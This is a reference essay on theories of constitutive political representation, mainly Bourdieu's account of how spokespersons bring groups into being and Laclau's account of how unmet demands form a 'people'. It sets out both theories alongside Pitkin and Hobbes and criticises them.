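# How representatives make the groups they represent: Bourdieu, Laclau and AI systems that speak for people

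## What does it mean to say that a representative makes the group?

Political representation is the practice of one person or body speaking or acting for other people, as a member of parliament does for a district, a union official for the workers in a trade, or a charity for the homeless. Some philosophers and sociologists hold that representatives help create their constituency, the set of people they claim to speak or act for. This reverses the order most people assume, in which a group already has interests and opinions and its representative conveys them. Representation is constitutive when it helps create the group rather than only reporting the will of one that already exists. Two of the most developed theories of constitutive representation come from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau.

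### The ordinary picture

The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the ordinary picture its best-known wording in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). To represent is to "make present again", in the short version quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Hayat's *Representation as Proposition* (2019) quotes a longer version, in which the thing made present is "not present literally or in fact". Pitkin kept this core meaning in a later lecture. For example, France is not in the room at a state dinner, but a host who insults the French ambassador there has insulted France.

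If to represent a group is to make it present again, the group must already exist. Pitkin concluded that the represented must be "somehow logically prior" and that the representative must respond to them. Several theorists, including Laclau, dismissed this remark, but Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, thinks they misread it. On his reading, Pitkin was talking about justification. Representatives owe the represented reasons that refer to the interests of the represented, who owe no such reasons in return. One can accept that and still believe that representatives do a great deal to shape what people want.

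Hayat calls the ordinary picture of representation "composition" and divides it into three elements. A body of people already exists, some procedure draws a smaller body from it, and the smaller body is legitimate because it is made up of something found in the larger one, such as votes, opinions, interests or social characteristics. Elections and choosing citizens by lot both fit this description, although the two procedures are otherwise very different.

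The classic debate about whether representatives should obey their voters also assumes that those voters already exist and have opinions to obey or overrule. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgement, and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. On the opposing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates mainly with James Madison, representatives should follow the expressed preferences of the people who sent them.

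The picture's one large attraction is that it supplies a test for misrepresentation. If the people and their wishes exist before anyone represents them, an observer can check for a gap between what the people wanted and what the representative did. Hayat rejects the picture as a description but concedes that anyone who gives it up loses this test and has to find another.

### Hobbes and the multitude

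The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had denied part of this picture three centuries before Pitkin described it. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he begins with the theatre and the law court. For Hobbes, an actor speaks or acts in another's name. The author "owns" those words and deeds, and gave the actor authority to perform them. Whatever the actor agrees to within that authority binds the author as if the author had agreed to it in person.

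Hobbes then argues that a multitude is by nature many, and becomes one person only when one representer speaks for all of it. In his words, "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" makes it one. Suppose that forty households in a block of flats want the lift mended. If each writes to the landlord separately, the landlord gets forty complaints, some of which contradict each other. Once every household has signed a form authorising the same solicitor, "the residents" can sue, settle and be bound by the settlement. They need not agree about anything except the solicitor. Where the representative is an assembly, Hobbes counts the voice of its majority as the voice of all, which is again a rule about the representer.

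Hayat counts Hobbes among the thinkers for whom representation imposes an identity on the represented. He has good grounds for this in the later part of *Leviathan*, where the act that unites the multitude also makes its members subjects of a sovereign. The chapter on persons is milder, since Hobbes requires the consent of "every one of that Multitude in particular" and allows each member to limit the commission, in which case nobody owns more of the representer's actions than he authorised. So for Hobbes, separate individuals who can each give or withhold authority exist before any representer does, but they are not yet united.

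For Hobbes, a representative can speak even for something that has no will. An overseer can speak for a bridge, and a rector for a church. Bridges and churches cannot authorise anybody, so the authority has to come from an owner or a government.

### Bourdieu and Laclau

Bourdieu (1930–2002) came from the Béarn, a rural region in the French Pyrenees, did his early research in Algeria during the colonial war, and later held a chair at the Collège de France in Paris. Calhoun's essay *Pierre Bourdieu* lists among his subjects the houses of Kabyle peasants in Algeria, marriage in the Béarn, amateur photography, museum visitors and universities. Riley's *Bourdieu's Class Theory* (2017) recounts that in the 1990s he moved further left and published *La misère du monde*, a huge collection of interviews about the damage free-market policies had done to ordinary lives. In *Symbolic Power and Democratic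 Practice* (2005), Wacquant remembers him as the most intensely political person he had ever met, though not someone who was "into" politics in the conventional sense.

Bourdieu argues that a spokesperson, someone whom others recognise as entitled to speak and act in a group's name, receives from the group the power to create the group. He develops this argument in several short texts. The central one is the essay "Delegation and Political Fetishism" (*La délégation et le fétichisme politique*), which appears in English in his collection *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), alongside an essay on regional identity. *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups* (1985), an article, sets out the theory of class behind the argument.

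Laclau (1935–2014) studied history in Buenos Aires and belonged to a small Argentine party, the Socialist Party of the National Left, until 1969, when the historian Eric Hobsbawm backed his admission to Oxford. He took his doctorate at the University of Essex and became Professor of Political Theory there in 1986. In Argentina he is associated with Peronism, the movement Juan Perón built in the 1940s around the claim to stand for the country's working people. The two books most relevant here are *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which he wrote with his partner, the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe, and *On Populist Reason* (2005). The later book gives his account of how a "people" forms, in which a single word or name, the empty signifier, comes to stand for many different demands.

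Bourdieu and Laclau both argued against the traditional Marxist view that a class exists first and politics comes afterwards. Marxists distinguished a class "in itself", people with the same place in economic production, from a class "for itself", the same people once they have become conscious of their position and organised. Bourdieu complains in his 1985 article that Marxists had only two accounts of how the first becomes the second. Either economic conditions mature and the organised class necessarily follows, or the workers come to see the truth under the Party's guidance. Both accounts leave out the people who speak in the name of the class and the work they do to convince others that it exists.

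Bourdieu's replacement keeps part of the old view. He says a sociologist can sort people who occupy similar positions into classes, much as a zoologist sorts animals, and can predict a good deal about them from their class. But such a class exists only on paper. It is at most a "probable class", a set of people who would be easier to organise than most other sets. Workers, for example, are easier to mobilise on their own than together with their bosses, although an appeal to the nation in an international crisis may mobilise both.

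Laclau and Mouffe broke with Marxism on a different point. They rejected economic determinism, and with it the belief that class struggle is the most important conflict in any society. If the economy does not determine which conflict matters most, workers have no predetermined political role, and somebody has to build a movement out of people with different grievances.

### Signs, and words that do things

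Both theories rely on an idea from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. Saussure divided every sign into a signifier, which people perceive, and a signified, the concept it calls up. The sound of the word "tree", for example, is a signifier, and the concept of a tree is its signified. Nothing in the sound suits it to the concept, and French speakers use *arbre* instead. What the concept covers also depends on the other words in the language. "Tree" covers what it does partly because English also has the word "bush".

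The same division applies to the names of groups. The word "pensioners" is a signifier. The idea it calls up, perhaps of someone frail and thrifty who worries about the heating bill, is the signified. Both differ from the several million people over a certain age, many of whom are nothing like that. Fossen uses "referent" for whatever a description picks out, as opposed to how the description portrays it.

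Bourdieu applies Saussure's distinction between signifier and signified to politics, treating the spokesperson as the signifier and the group as the signified. In a passage that Hayat quotes, he writes that "the sign creates the thing signified". This is a stronger claim than Saussure's. Saussure's signified is a concept, and it is unsurprising that a word and a concept arise together, but Bourdieu's is a group of actual people who can gather in the street. Linguistics alone cannot show that speech produces such a group, so he also needs an argument about power. Hayat adds that the analogy holds at least for dominated groups, which leaves open how far it applies to others.

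The other borrowed idea comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed in the mid-twentieth century that people often use sentences that look like descriptions to perform actions. A registrar who tells a couple "I now pronounce you married" marries them by saying so. Austin called such a sentence a performative utterance. It works only when the right person says it in the right circumstances, so a passer-by who said the same words would not marry the couple.

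Bourdieu's essay on regional identity gives a similar political example. He traces the word "region" to the Latin *regere fines*, the act by which a king laid down boundaries in straight lines. The king decreed where one territory stopped rather than discovering it, and because people recognised his authority, the decree, in Bourdieu's phrase, "brings into existence what it asserts". Bourdieu thinks sentences that look like plain description can work in a similar way. When militants in the south of France asserted the unity of the Occitan language, a scholar could easily point out how far the dialects differed, but the assertion might still help to produce the unity it described.

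The comparison with a wedding is only partly apt. The registrar's words take effect at once because the law already gives them force. "We are one people" takes effect, if it ever does, when enough listeners start to behave accordingly. Fossen gives the example of a painter who shows a rather unimposing king as majestic. The king sees the portrait, gains confidence, carries himself differently, and in time becomes majestic. The portrait changed him only because he was there to see it and act on what he saw.

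### Four things that a representative might make

"Making the group" can mean several things, and arguments about it often shift from one meaning to another. Take the people who look after a sick parent or spouse at home without pay.

Someone may first have to make the category by classing these people together as "carers". A government statistician can do this without meeting any of them. People's sense of belonging is a separate matter. A woman who nurses her father may think of herself simply as his daughter for years after the word "carer" has entered the law. A third element is a shared will, such as a preference among carers for a weekly allowance over extra places in day centres. The fourth is the capacity to act as one, which carers have when an association can strike a bargain with a minister and its members will keep to it.

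This sorting is this reference's own, and later sections use it. It is useful because a group can have some of the four without the others. Passengers on a stranded train share a will for an hour or so, and little else. Left-handed people are a familiar category with no common programme. Hobbes's argument concerns the capacity to act, which the households with their solicitor have without any sense of belonging together. Bourdieu's king makes a category when he draws his line, but people on the same side of it may take generations to feel that they have anything in common. Evidence that a spokesperson invented a group's name therefore does not show that anyone identifies with it, or that those who do want the same thing.

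Nobody in this debate claims that representation creates individual human beings. Hayat says explicitly that representation makes the represented a political subject but does not give them their material existence. Bourdieu goes further and holds that much else exists before representation, including real economic and cultural distances between people, and unease and expectations that each of them has so far felt alone.

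The founding of the United States is the hardest case for this point. The signers of the Declaration of Independence spoke in the name of a people which, as the French philosopher Jacques Derrida observed, did not exist as such before the Declaration. Fossen replies that people in the plural still had to exist to hear the claim and take it up. He notes that they could also reject it, either by saying "I'm not one of you" and refusing to belong, or by saying "that's not who we are" and accepting membership but rejecting the description.

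## How does a spokesperson bring a group into being, according to Bourdieu?

"Delegation and Political Fetishism" began as a lecture that Bourdieu gave to an association of Protestant students in Paris in June 1983. He opens by asking how a delegate can have power over the people who gave it to him. If a woman authorises her brother to sign the sale of her flat, it is fairly clear what she has lent him. A union's general secretary also gets his power from others, the union's members, but he can then call them out on strike and scold them for missing meetings.

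Bourdieu argues that a crowd often becomes a group only by acquiring a spokesperson. The spokesperson's power comes partly from numbers, since someone who holds the combined powers of a crowd outweighs any one person in it. But Bourdieu thinks this explanation leaves out the more important part, because it assumes that the crowd was already a group when it handed over its powers.

Bourdieu quotes Hobbes as a predecessor, but unlike Hobbes's individuals, most of the people Bourdieu describes do not know that they are authorising someone. He admits that he describes delegation as if it were a deliberate act only to make it easier to follow, much as philosophers describe a social contract that nobody signed.

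### From separate people to an office

The process starts with people who live in similar conditions but have little to do with one another. Bourdieu calls them "serial", a word he borrows from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. Each can speak and act only for himself, and the people in these conditions change all the time.

Suppose a town council cancels the last evening bus on route 12. About three hundred people used it, including nurses coming off a shift and students with bar jobs, and most know each other only by sight, if at all. Anne, a nurse, writes to complain and gets a standard reply. She writes again on headed paper as secretary of the Route 12 Users' Group, and this time the council invites the group to a meeting.

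Bourdieu says a group exists once it has a permanent organ of representation, with an office, paid officials, a seal, an acronym, a rubber stamp and rules about who may sign. The office stays open after the members have gone home, its signature remains valid when a different person signs, and other institutions have an address to write to. Through this delegation from individuals to an office, the office can stand in for people who come and go.

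The bus users, however, delegated nothing to Anne, since she invented the office on her own. Bourdieu writes that a group constitutes itself by giving itself an office, which is circular if the group doesn't exist until the office does.

### From the office to a person

The office then appoints somebody to speak for it. Bourdieu thinks people notice this second delegation, from the office to a person, much less than the first. His model is the Catholic Church, where a priest's authority to address his parishioners comes from the Church, not from them. The same happens when a party's central bureau chooses its general secretary. The word "delegate" helps to hide who made the appointment. A secretary appointed by a committee of nine can truthfully call himself the union's delegate, and many listeners will assume that the members chose him.

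Members also hand over more than they realise. They cannot foresee the questions their delegate will have to answer, so they sign a blank cheque. Bourdieu compares this with what medieval writers called *fides implicita*, an implicit faith by which people put themselves in an institution's hands. People with less education, he argues, depend more on somebody else to put their case, so they hand over more. Bourdieu concludes that a kind of embezzlement is possible from the moment people delegate.

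The person appointed is one member of the group, and he stands for all of it. French newspapers reported that the CGT, the union confederation close to the Communist Party, "was received at the Élysée" when only a few of its officials had gone to the president's palace. A flag can also stand for a whole group, but a spokesperson is a sign that can talk and tell people what he stands for. He can also call the group onto the street. Bourdieu points to the endless arguments over how many people attended a demonstration, which matter because the spokesperson uses the turnout to prove that he has supporters. The people who march are usually the most convinced, but spectators may take a crowd of ten thousand to show what several million think.

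### The circle, and the king who does not exist

The spokesperson gets his authority from the group, and the group exists as a group because he represents it. Bourdieu writes that it is "more or less just as true" to say that the spokesperson creates the group as to say that the group creates the spokesperson. The spokesperson may eventually seem, even to himself, to be the cause of his own power.

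Bourdieu calls this political fetishism. He takes the word "fetishism" from Karl Marx, who used it for things that people make and then treat as if they had a life of their own. Marx was writing about economic value, and Bourdieu admits that he is stretching the idea. The political version concerns charisma. Supporters attribute a leader's power to his voice or courage and overlook their own part in giving it to him.

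Ordinary grammar makes the circle harder to notice. In 1905 the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed the sentence "the present King of France is bald". France had no king, but anyone who asserts the sentence is also claiming that there is one. Bourdieu argues in his 1985 article that every statement with "the working class" as its subject hides a claim of this kind. If a union leader says that the working class rejects the budget and an opponent says that the working class supports it, both take for granted that there is a working class with a view on the budget. Bourdieu finds the same hidden claim in sentences about the People, the University and the State, and compares it with the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone.

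The grammar explains how belief in the group can spread without anybody examining it, but taking the group for granted does not make it exist. To explain how the belief could come true, Bourdieu also relies on the parties and unions whose officials have a vital interest in the belief and work to spread it, and on what the members of a class on paper really do have in common. He thinks that these together give the working class a real existence, of the kind that institutions have. It exists in the minds of workers, in the minds of people who are nothing like workers, and in the organisations that speak for it.

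### The oracle effect

Bourdieu uses the term "oracle effect" for speaking with the authority of a group that one's own speech brings into existence. The term recalls Delphi in ancient Greece, where priests interpreted the oracle's words, so that anyone who doubted the priest seemed to doubt the god. The effect depends on the speaker's modesty. He says that he is nothing and only passes on what the people want, and since the people are everything, he can claim a great deal by speaking for them. Bourdieu draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's *The Antichrist*, where the priest calls his own will God, and adds that a politician can call his own will "the people" or "the nation". Nietzsche's priest also makes himself necessary by insisting that the sacred text is too difficult to read without help.

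Speaking in a group's name lets a spokesperson move from saying what is to saying what people must do. Bourdieu asks who would follow him if he, one sociologist, told people to refuse the Pershing missiles, American nuclear weapons then bound for West Germany. It would be different, he says, if he could speak in the name of the masses, or of the masses and Science.

A spokesperson who says "we" instead of "I" can instruct members of a group while seeming only to report what the group believes. A party official who wants sociologists to study the workers says "we think you should", or that the needs of society require it. The listener belongs to the group, and her membership is part of what makes her really a teacher or really a Catholic. If she disagrees with "we", she puts that membership in doubt.

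She can still answer that this is not what the group thinks, but Bourdieu believes that such an answer carries little weight from one person alone. To tell a spokesperson "you are not the group", he says, a person must found another group and be accepted as its delegate. He thinks dissent becomes almost physically impossible in an assembly that votes by a show of hands.

Bourdieu's longest illustration is socialist realism, the official art of the Soviet Union, which presented the people as bare-chested, sun-tanned workers holding torches high and gazing into the future. He thinks these figures reflect the ideal of minor party intellectuals who feared real workers and replaced them with an improved version. This interpretation is plausible, but he offers no evidence of what workers thought of the pictures, though he grants that the art may have superficially satisfied a popular taste for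 realism.

### Why nobody has to lie

People who saw that an official was giving them orders in his own interest would presumably stop obeying. Bourdieu therefore holds that this sort of power needs misrecognition, which means that people accept it because they mistake it for service. The word "minister" comes from the Latin for "servant", and Bourdieu cites Immanuel Kant's remark that clergymen may use this modest title while they rule over their congregations. If Bourdieu is right, such power can end only when people see how arbitrary it is.

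This is probably too strong, because some of the bus users may think Anne bossy and suspect that she enjoys the attention, but still let her carry on because they don't want to spend their own evenings at the town hall. They would see her power and accept it in exchange for being spared the work. Bourdieu lists reasons why people depend on delegates, but he says little about people who do so while recognising the power it gives the delegate.

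The spokesperson usually misrecognises his power too. Bourdieu says the imposture succeeds because the impostor sincerely takes himself for something he is not. Bourdieu thinks eighteenth-century critics of religion such as Helvétius and d'Holbach were naive to portray priests as deliberate swindlers.

Homology, the rough match between positions in politics and positions in society, explains how a spokesperson can be sincere. Bourdieu divides society into fields, such as politics and journalism, each with its own rules and prizes. A politician wants to silence an opponent, keep his seat or chair a committee, and his voters gave him none of these aims. But the left in politics corresponds to the poor in society, and the right to the rich. When a left-wing politician attacks a right-wing one to settle a personal score, he also helps the poor against the rich, whether or not he had them in mind.

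Bourdieu gives the example of two French publications, the left-wing *Nouvel Observateur* and the right-wing *Figaro*. Their journalists stand in the same relation to each other as their readers do. When a journalist at the *Nouvel Observateur* scores off his rival at the *Figaro*, he and his readers both enjoy it, so he pleases them without having to be bribed.

Bourdieu grants that the interests of delegates sometimes conflict with those of the people they speak for. He claims only that the two coincide far more often than they would by chance, and he gives no figures. In the 1985 article he applies the idea to intellectuals who take up the workers' cause. Intellectuals have less power than businessmen, as workers have less power than their employers, and this similarity encourages them to form an alliance. Bourdieu says such an alliance always rests on a misunderstanding, because a professor's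 position is similar to a worker's in one respect and very different in most others.

If homology works as Bourdieu describes, neither a spokesperson's sincerity nor his self-interest is good evidence of whether he serves the group. To find out, one would have to look at what the group gets.

### How the organisation comes to serve itself

At first, the delegate has to keep up some connection with the people he speaks for. Once an organisation has a permanent staff, he also answers to his colleagues. Bourdieu takes an example from the historian Marc Ferro's work on the Russian Revolution. In the first district soviets and factory committees, everyone came and talked. After a committee chose a party worker to run its affairs, people came less often. The organisation now called the meetings, and those who attended were there to approve its decisions and show that it had supporters. Officials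 then complained that ordinary members were apathetic.

Time explains much of the official's advantage. He does all day what other people do in the evening, if at all. He learns the procedures and the jargon, and he can wait until his critics are tired. Bourdieu thinks the same thing happens in research institutes. Administrators talk about "priorities" and "social need", the researchers stop attending, and the administrators complain about their absence.

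The German sociologist Robert Michels described the rule of party officials in the early twentieth century, and Bourdieu cites him with some approval. Michels attributed their rule partly to human nature, to the incompetence of the masses and their need for leaders. Bourdieu argues instead that members become indifferent because officials have taken the power. Ferro's sequence is consistent with that claim but does not establish it. Attendance might well have dropped anyway as the excitement of the first months wore off, and a committee that nobody attends has good reason to appoint someone to run it.

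Bourdieu also states a law about who gets promoted. An apparatus, his word for a party machine or a church hierarchy, "gives everything" to those who give it everything because they have nothing outside it. Senior officials promote people they can rely on, and the most reliable are those who would lose everything if they left. The Soviet writer Alexander Zinoviev attributed Stalin's success to his extraordinary mediocrity. Bourdieu answers that people rise because they lack a reputation, profession or following that would allow them to take liberties, not because they are dull.

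This would explain why, in the French Communist Party of the 1950s, a 25-year-old intellectual could have an audience that otherwise only famous authors had. The party had given him the audience and could take it away. Older members who had made a name for themselves were more likely to argue, and the party could use young ones against them. A sense of danger strengthens this discipline, because a party that is at war, or whose leaders persuade it that it is, will treat an internal critic as an ally of the enemy. But Bourdieu expects members to become less willing to trust their delegates unconditionally as the general level of education rises.

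### The president of the Société des agrégés

Bourdieu takes an example of usurpation from the protests and strikes of May 1968. Throughout them, M. Bayet spoke on behalf of the *agrégés*, the teachers who have passed France's most prestigious competitive teaching examination. He was president of the Société des agrégés, which, according to Bourdieu, had practically no base at the time. The press still quoted him, because journalists deal with spokespersons and dismiss what anyone else says as personal opinion.

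An agrégé who disagreed could protest in public or draw up a petition, but would still be only one person, or one name on a list, against the president of a society. Bourdieu adds that the fewer supporters a spokesperson has, the less likely it is that any of them will contradict him, so a lack of protest may show only that he has no supporters. Around 20 May, he reports, opponents responded with a second Société des agrégés, which appeared in the newspapers with its own general secretary, seal and office.

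The story rests largely on Bourdieu's word. He gives no membership figures for the old society and does not say who founded the new one. Some of the background is easier to check. In the staff elections of 1965, agrégés had given 59 per cent of their votes to the SNES, a large teachers' union, 25 per cent to the SGEN and 14 per cent to the SNALC. IRHSES's *AG et commissions professeurs-élèves dans les lycées en Mai-juin 1968* (2019) describes the SNES as by far the largest union in the lycées, and secondary teachers as one of the professions most active in that spring's strikes and demonstrations. Verneuil observes in *Conservatisme social et réformisme pédagogique?* that the unions' views on teaching had lined up with their political ideologies on the eve of the protests. Agrégés therefore already had elected representatives from several unions, and they had no single opinion for M. Bayet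 to pass on.

His society did not create the agrégés either. IRHSES, a research institute attached to the SNES that studies the history of teachers' unions, dates their corps to the eighteenth century and the society to 1914, so the category existed for more than a century before the society spoke for it. People who had passed such a hard examination probably felt part of a group anyway. In 1968, M. Bayet added the appearance of a shared will. The case shows how easily one man can speak in a group's name, but it is weak evidence that spokespersons bring groups into being.

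The French state has a better claim to have made the agrégés, and Bourdieu's account of official naming explains how. People constantly try to impose names on each other. These attempts range from the insult, which commits only the person who utters it and invites another in return, to the name that an official gives on behalf of the state. Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate physical violence, and Bourdieu adds a monopoly of legitimate symbolic violence, the power to impose a classification that everyone must recognise. A woman with the title of agrégée therefore does not have to persuade anyone that she is one.

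Such names have material effects, since someone who holds a title may be paid differently from someone who does the same work without it. They also affect how people present themselves. Bourdieu notes that a French primary-school teacher, an *instituteur*, may prefer to call himself an *enseignant*, a vaguer word that also covers university lecturers. The national statistics office, INSEE, takes part in this naming when it draws up the official list of occupations, because employers and employees then bargain over the names on it.

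People who share a title also tend to form associations to protect its value, as doctors do. So the state can make it easier for a spokesperson to emerge by creating a category whose members have something to defend. Unlike Anne with her headed paper, the state hardly needs anyone to take up its claim before the claim has force.

### Who needs a spokesperson?

Bourdieu believes that people with little power face a dilemma, which he calls an antinomy. They have no political voice on their own, but to get one they must hand their power to a spokesperson, who may use it for himself. He sees both outcomes as kinds of dispossession. For example, if members of a Communist Party want to remove its leaders, they become separate individuals again. They have to find a spokesperson, then an office, then a group, and the party will condemn them for factionalism.

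The dominant face this dilemma less, or not at all. The existing order already suits them, and it continues as long as each of them behaves sensibly and looks after his own affairs. A landlord, for example, can raise the rent in line with the market without a party to organise landlords. Bourdieu allows one exception, the periods of restoration after a great crisis, when the dominant also have to organise.

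Bourdieu says he draws this contrast for the sake of simplicity, and it is too simple. Employers have federations and doctors have professional bodies, in quiet times as well as after crises. In a footnote he concedes that the dominant do delegate, though with some reluctance, because people who praise their own activities are less convincing than a third party who praises them. His own examples also weaken the contrast. He lists managers and teachers next to the proletariat as groups that could reach collective existence only through a spokesperson, yet agrégés were not badly off. It seems more accurate to say that everyone who wants to act collectively needs a spokesperson, and that the rich can more often do without acting collectively.

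A bad spokesperson also harms some groups more than others. The agrégés who disliked M. Bayet could write well and knew how to set up a society, and somebody set one up within weeks. Farm labourers with the same complaint might have waited years for one.

### Is the circle vicious?

Unions and parties do form, so it can't be true both that nobody has authority to speak until there is a group and that there is no group until somebody has that authority. That would be a vicious circle in which each had to exist before the other, and neither could begin.

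The difficulty goes away once we date the steps. In January, Anne writes to the council and claims an authority she does not have. The council answers, perhaps because dealing with one correspondent is easier than dealing with three hundred. In February she pins the invitation up at the bus stop, and eleven people come to her kitchen. In March she can truthfully tell the council that she speaks for a dozen users, and when the local paper prints this, forty more get in touch. Her authority in March depends on the group as it was in February, and the group in April depends on that authority, so no step depends on a later one. Only the January letter is irregular. Bourdieu calls this kind of step a "provisional or definitive usurpation". He says that someone who names a new group takes a power he is not yet entitled to, and that the naming works if others come to recognise it.

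Much of what Bourdieu writes supports this reading. He describes recognised groups, such as the agrégés, as products of a long and slow collective effort, which he says would have failed if the groups had been completely artificial. How well the effort works depends on who is speaking and on what the listeners have in common. He says that without a spokesperson the group would not exist, but immediately adds "or at least, would not exist fully, as a represented group". He reserves his boldest claim, that the sign creates the thing signified, for what he calls the limiting case of dominated groups.

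These qualifications remove the paradox from the theory and make its claim more modest. In January the bus users were people with the same grievance, and by April some of them could act together. "The spokesperson creates the group" sounds startling because it uses "group" for both. More precisely, a spokesperson can turn people who might organise into an organised group.

Most claims of this kind fail. According to Bourdieu, for one to succeed, the speaker needs recognition and the listeners need to have similar living conditions. Both requirements are reasonable, but he gives no way to measure them, so any failure can be explained afterwards by too little of one or the other. A better test would compare people in similar positions who had different spokespersons. Bourdieu says that working classes in equivalent positions in different European countries had organisations that gave quite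 different accounts of their interests, and he attributes this to each country's political history. If living conditions alone made the group, the accounts should have been much more alike. But he makes the point in a footnote, without comparing any two countries.

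## How do separate demands become a people, according to Laclau?

Bourdieu begins with people who live in similar conditions and have nobody to speak for them, whereas Laclau (2005), in *On Populist Reason*, begins with demands. He thinks that taking the group as the basic unit assumes what needs explaining. If "the people" exist from the start, a populist movement can only express what they already think. Starting with demands lets Laclau ask how people who wanted different things came to see themselves as one people.

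Laclau uses the word "populism" for this process rather than for a type of party or a set of beliefs. Earlier scholars had tried to define populism by its features. Peter Wiles, for instance, listed twenty-four and devoted the second part of his essay to the exceptions. Laclau finds populism both in Mao Zedong's Long March and in the campaigns of Adhemar de Barros, a corrupt Brazilian politician of the 1950s who admitted in his own motto that he stole. The two men had little in common except that both appealed to the underdog against the established order.

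### From a request to a chain

In Laclau's first example, which is imaginary, large numbers of farm workers leave the countryside and settle in shanty towns on the edge of an industrial city. They have nowhere decent to live, and some ask the local authorities for help. At this stage their demand is only a request. The English word "demand" can also mean a claim, as in "demand an explanation", and Laclau likes this ambiguity because a people begins to form when requests turn into claims.

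If a council builds the houses that some families have asked for, the matter ends there. If it does nothing, the families may notice that their neighbours have asked for water, a clinic or a school and have got nothing either. As unmet demands accumulate, the council becomes less able to deal with each one separately, and the demands form what Laclau calls a chain of equivalence. A childless couple who want a tap may have no use for a school, and the two demands are equivalent only because the same council has refused both.

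Laclau insists that the demands in a chain have no positive feature in common. This is hard to believe of his example, since housing, water and schools are all things that poor families need from a city. Later in the book he concedes that the demands may resemble one another, and denies only that the resemblance is what unites them. This is more plausible, because neighbours can need the same things for years without acting together to demand them.

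An authority that deals with each demand on its merits follows what Laclau calls the logic of difference. People who stress what their demands have in common against the authority follow the logic of equivalence. Every society contains both logics. So does every chain of equivalent demands, because families who want water, for example, would have no reason to join if they stopped wanting it. In Mexican political slang during the long rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party, *el paquete*, "the parcel", meant a large set of demands presented together. The regime could absorb single demands, but it usually answered the parcel with repression.

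Refusal alone does not produce a lasting chain. Laclau's example comes from the historian George Rudé, who studied the riots over grain and bread prices that spread through the Paris region in 1775. People at Magny rioted after hearing about the revolt at Pontoise, seventeen miles away. The rioters attacked merchants, millers, bakers and richer farmers, but had no thought of replacing the government. Rudé attributes their failure to isolation. The army, the Church, the urban middle class and landowning peasants all opposed them, and the idea that the people should rule had not yet reached the poor. A hungry peasant in 1775 could only blame the baker for the price of bread, whereas during the Revolution he could add it to other grievances against the old order.

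### The frontier and the enemy

The refusals also divide the city between the families who want something and the council that will not give it to them. Laclau calls this line a frontier. In a small dispute everyone knows where it runs. But the chain may grow to include nurses who blame the health ministry, tenants who blame their landlords and students who blame the university. No single opponent has refused them all, so somebody has to name a common one, such as "the regime" or "the oligarchy". Laclau points out that nobody could infer from a demand for a tap that the oligarchy is to blame. The accusation comes from outside the demands, and it helps to create both sides, since "the people" are now those whom the oligarchy has wronged.

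The people in this sense are only part of the population. Laclau uses the Latin words *plebs* for the underprivileged and *populus* for all citizens. A populist movement is a plebs that claims to be the only legitimate populus. The migrants stop asking for a fair share of the city's money and start saying that they are the city and that the men who run it are not really part of it.

Laclau argues that the economy alone does not explain such a conflict, contrary to what Marxists would expect. In his example, the world price of wheat rises, so wheat producers want more land and drive peasant communities off it, and the peasants resist. Economics can explain everything up to the eviction, but not why the peasants fight instead of leaving. Most readers fill in that step from their own knowledge of people without noticing.

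The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek thinks this gives up too much. He argues that the conflict is built into society, and that populism blames it on a particular enemy. Laclau (2006), in *Why Constructing a People Is the Main Task of Radical Politics*, quotes him as saying that populists imagine an enemy "whose annihilation would restore balance and justice". Suppose that rents in the shanty town rise because the factories attract more workers than the city can house. A movement might blame a few moneylenders, but driving them out would not add any houses. Žižek's own example is the figure of the Jew, whom fascists blamed for everything wrong with society. He calls this reification, and he sees a long-term tendency towards fascism in all populism.

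Laclau has an easy answer to Žižek's charge of fascism. Žižek started from a passage about the Chartists, British radicals of the 1830s and 1840s who blamed society's evils on idlers and speculators, and noticed that fascists also identified their enemy as particular people. He then treated this feature of fascism as the destiny of every populist movement and stopped discussing the Chartists.

Laclau's more fundamental answer is that populists could distort a conflict only if it had an undistorted version, and he denies that it does. In Poland, the Communist regime had frustrated many different demands. If those demands had some positive content in common, somebody could have stated it directly. If they shared only their opposition to the regime, only a symbol could express it. The demands of Solidarność, the trade union that began among workers in Gdańsk, became that symbol. It united people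 who had no earlier common identity, so there was none for it to distort. Laclau adds that all politics, fascist or not, depends on such symbols.

This defence works better for the people than for their choice of enemy. An engineer can find out why a shanty town has no water, even if nobody can say who the people are. If the movement blames moneylenders when the cause is a broken pumping station, it is wrong. Laclau could accept this, but he says little about how a people might discover its mistake.

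### One demand stands for the rest

Laclau thinks the families feel only a vague solidarity until the chain has a symbol. He argues that the symbol must be one of the chain's own demands, one that circumstances have made more prominent than the others. Suppose the water lorry fails to come one summer, and a few dozen women carry empty buckets to the town hall. Newspapers print photographs of them. A month later, people who have a good well but are angry about the school are carrying buckets too. The demand for water is still a demand for a pipe and a tap, but it now also stands for all the other demands the city has refused.

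Laclau calls the process by which one demand comes to represent the others hegemony, a term he takes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. He draws each demand as a circle cut in half. The lower half is what makes the demand different from the others, and the upper half is the opposition to the regime that it shares with them. One circle rises above the row to represent them all. It remains a particular demand, but the more demands it represents, the less its own content matters, and so it becomes what Laclau calls an empty signifier.

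Laclau writes of signifiers that tend towards emptiness because no signifier is ever completely empty, since a word without any meaning would be mere noise. He also distinguishes emptiness from abstraction. "Basic services" is an abstract term that covers both taps and schools, and a council could use it as a budget heading. "Water" doesn't describe a school, but people who want a school can still express their demand through it. In the same way, Russians with quite different grievances in 1917 expressed them through the demands for bread, peace and land, even though those three words didn't summarize what everybody wanted. For a short time after 1989, "the market" in Eastern Europe also meant civil freedoms, an end to rule by bureaucrats and catching up with the West.

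This gives Laclau a reply to scholars who dismiss populist language as vague. A precise slogan would leave out most of the people the movement is trying to unite. He goes further with words such as "justice" and "order", which he thinks have no conceptual content and only name something people feel is missing. That seems exaggerated, because people who disagree about justice can usually agree that a judge who takes bribes is unjust.

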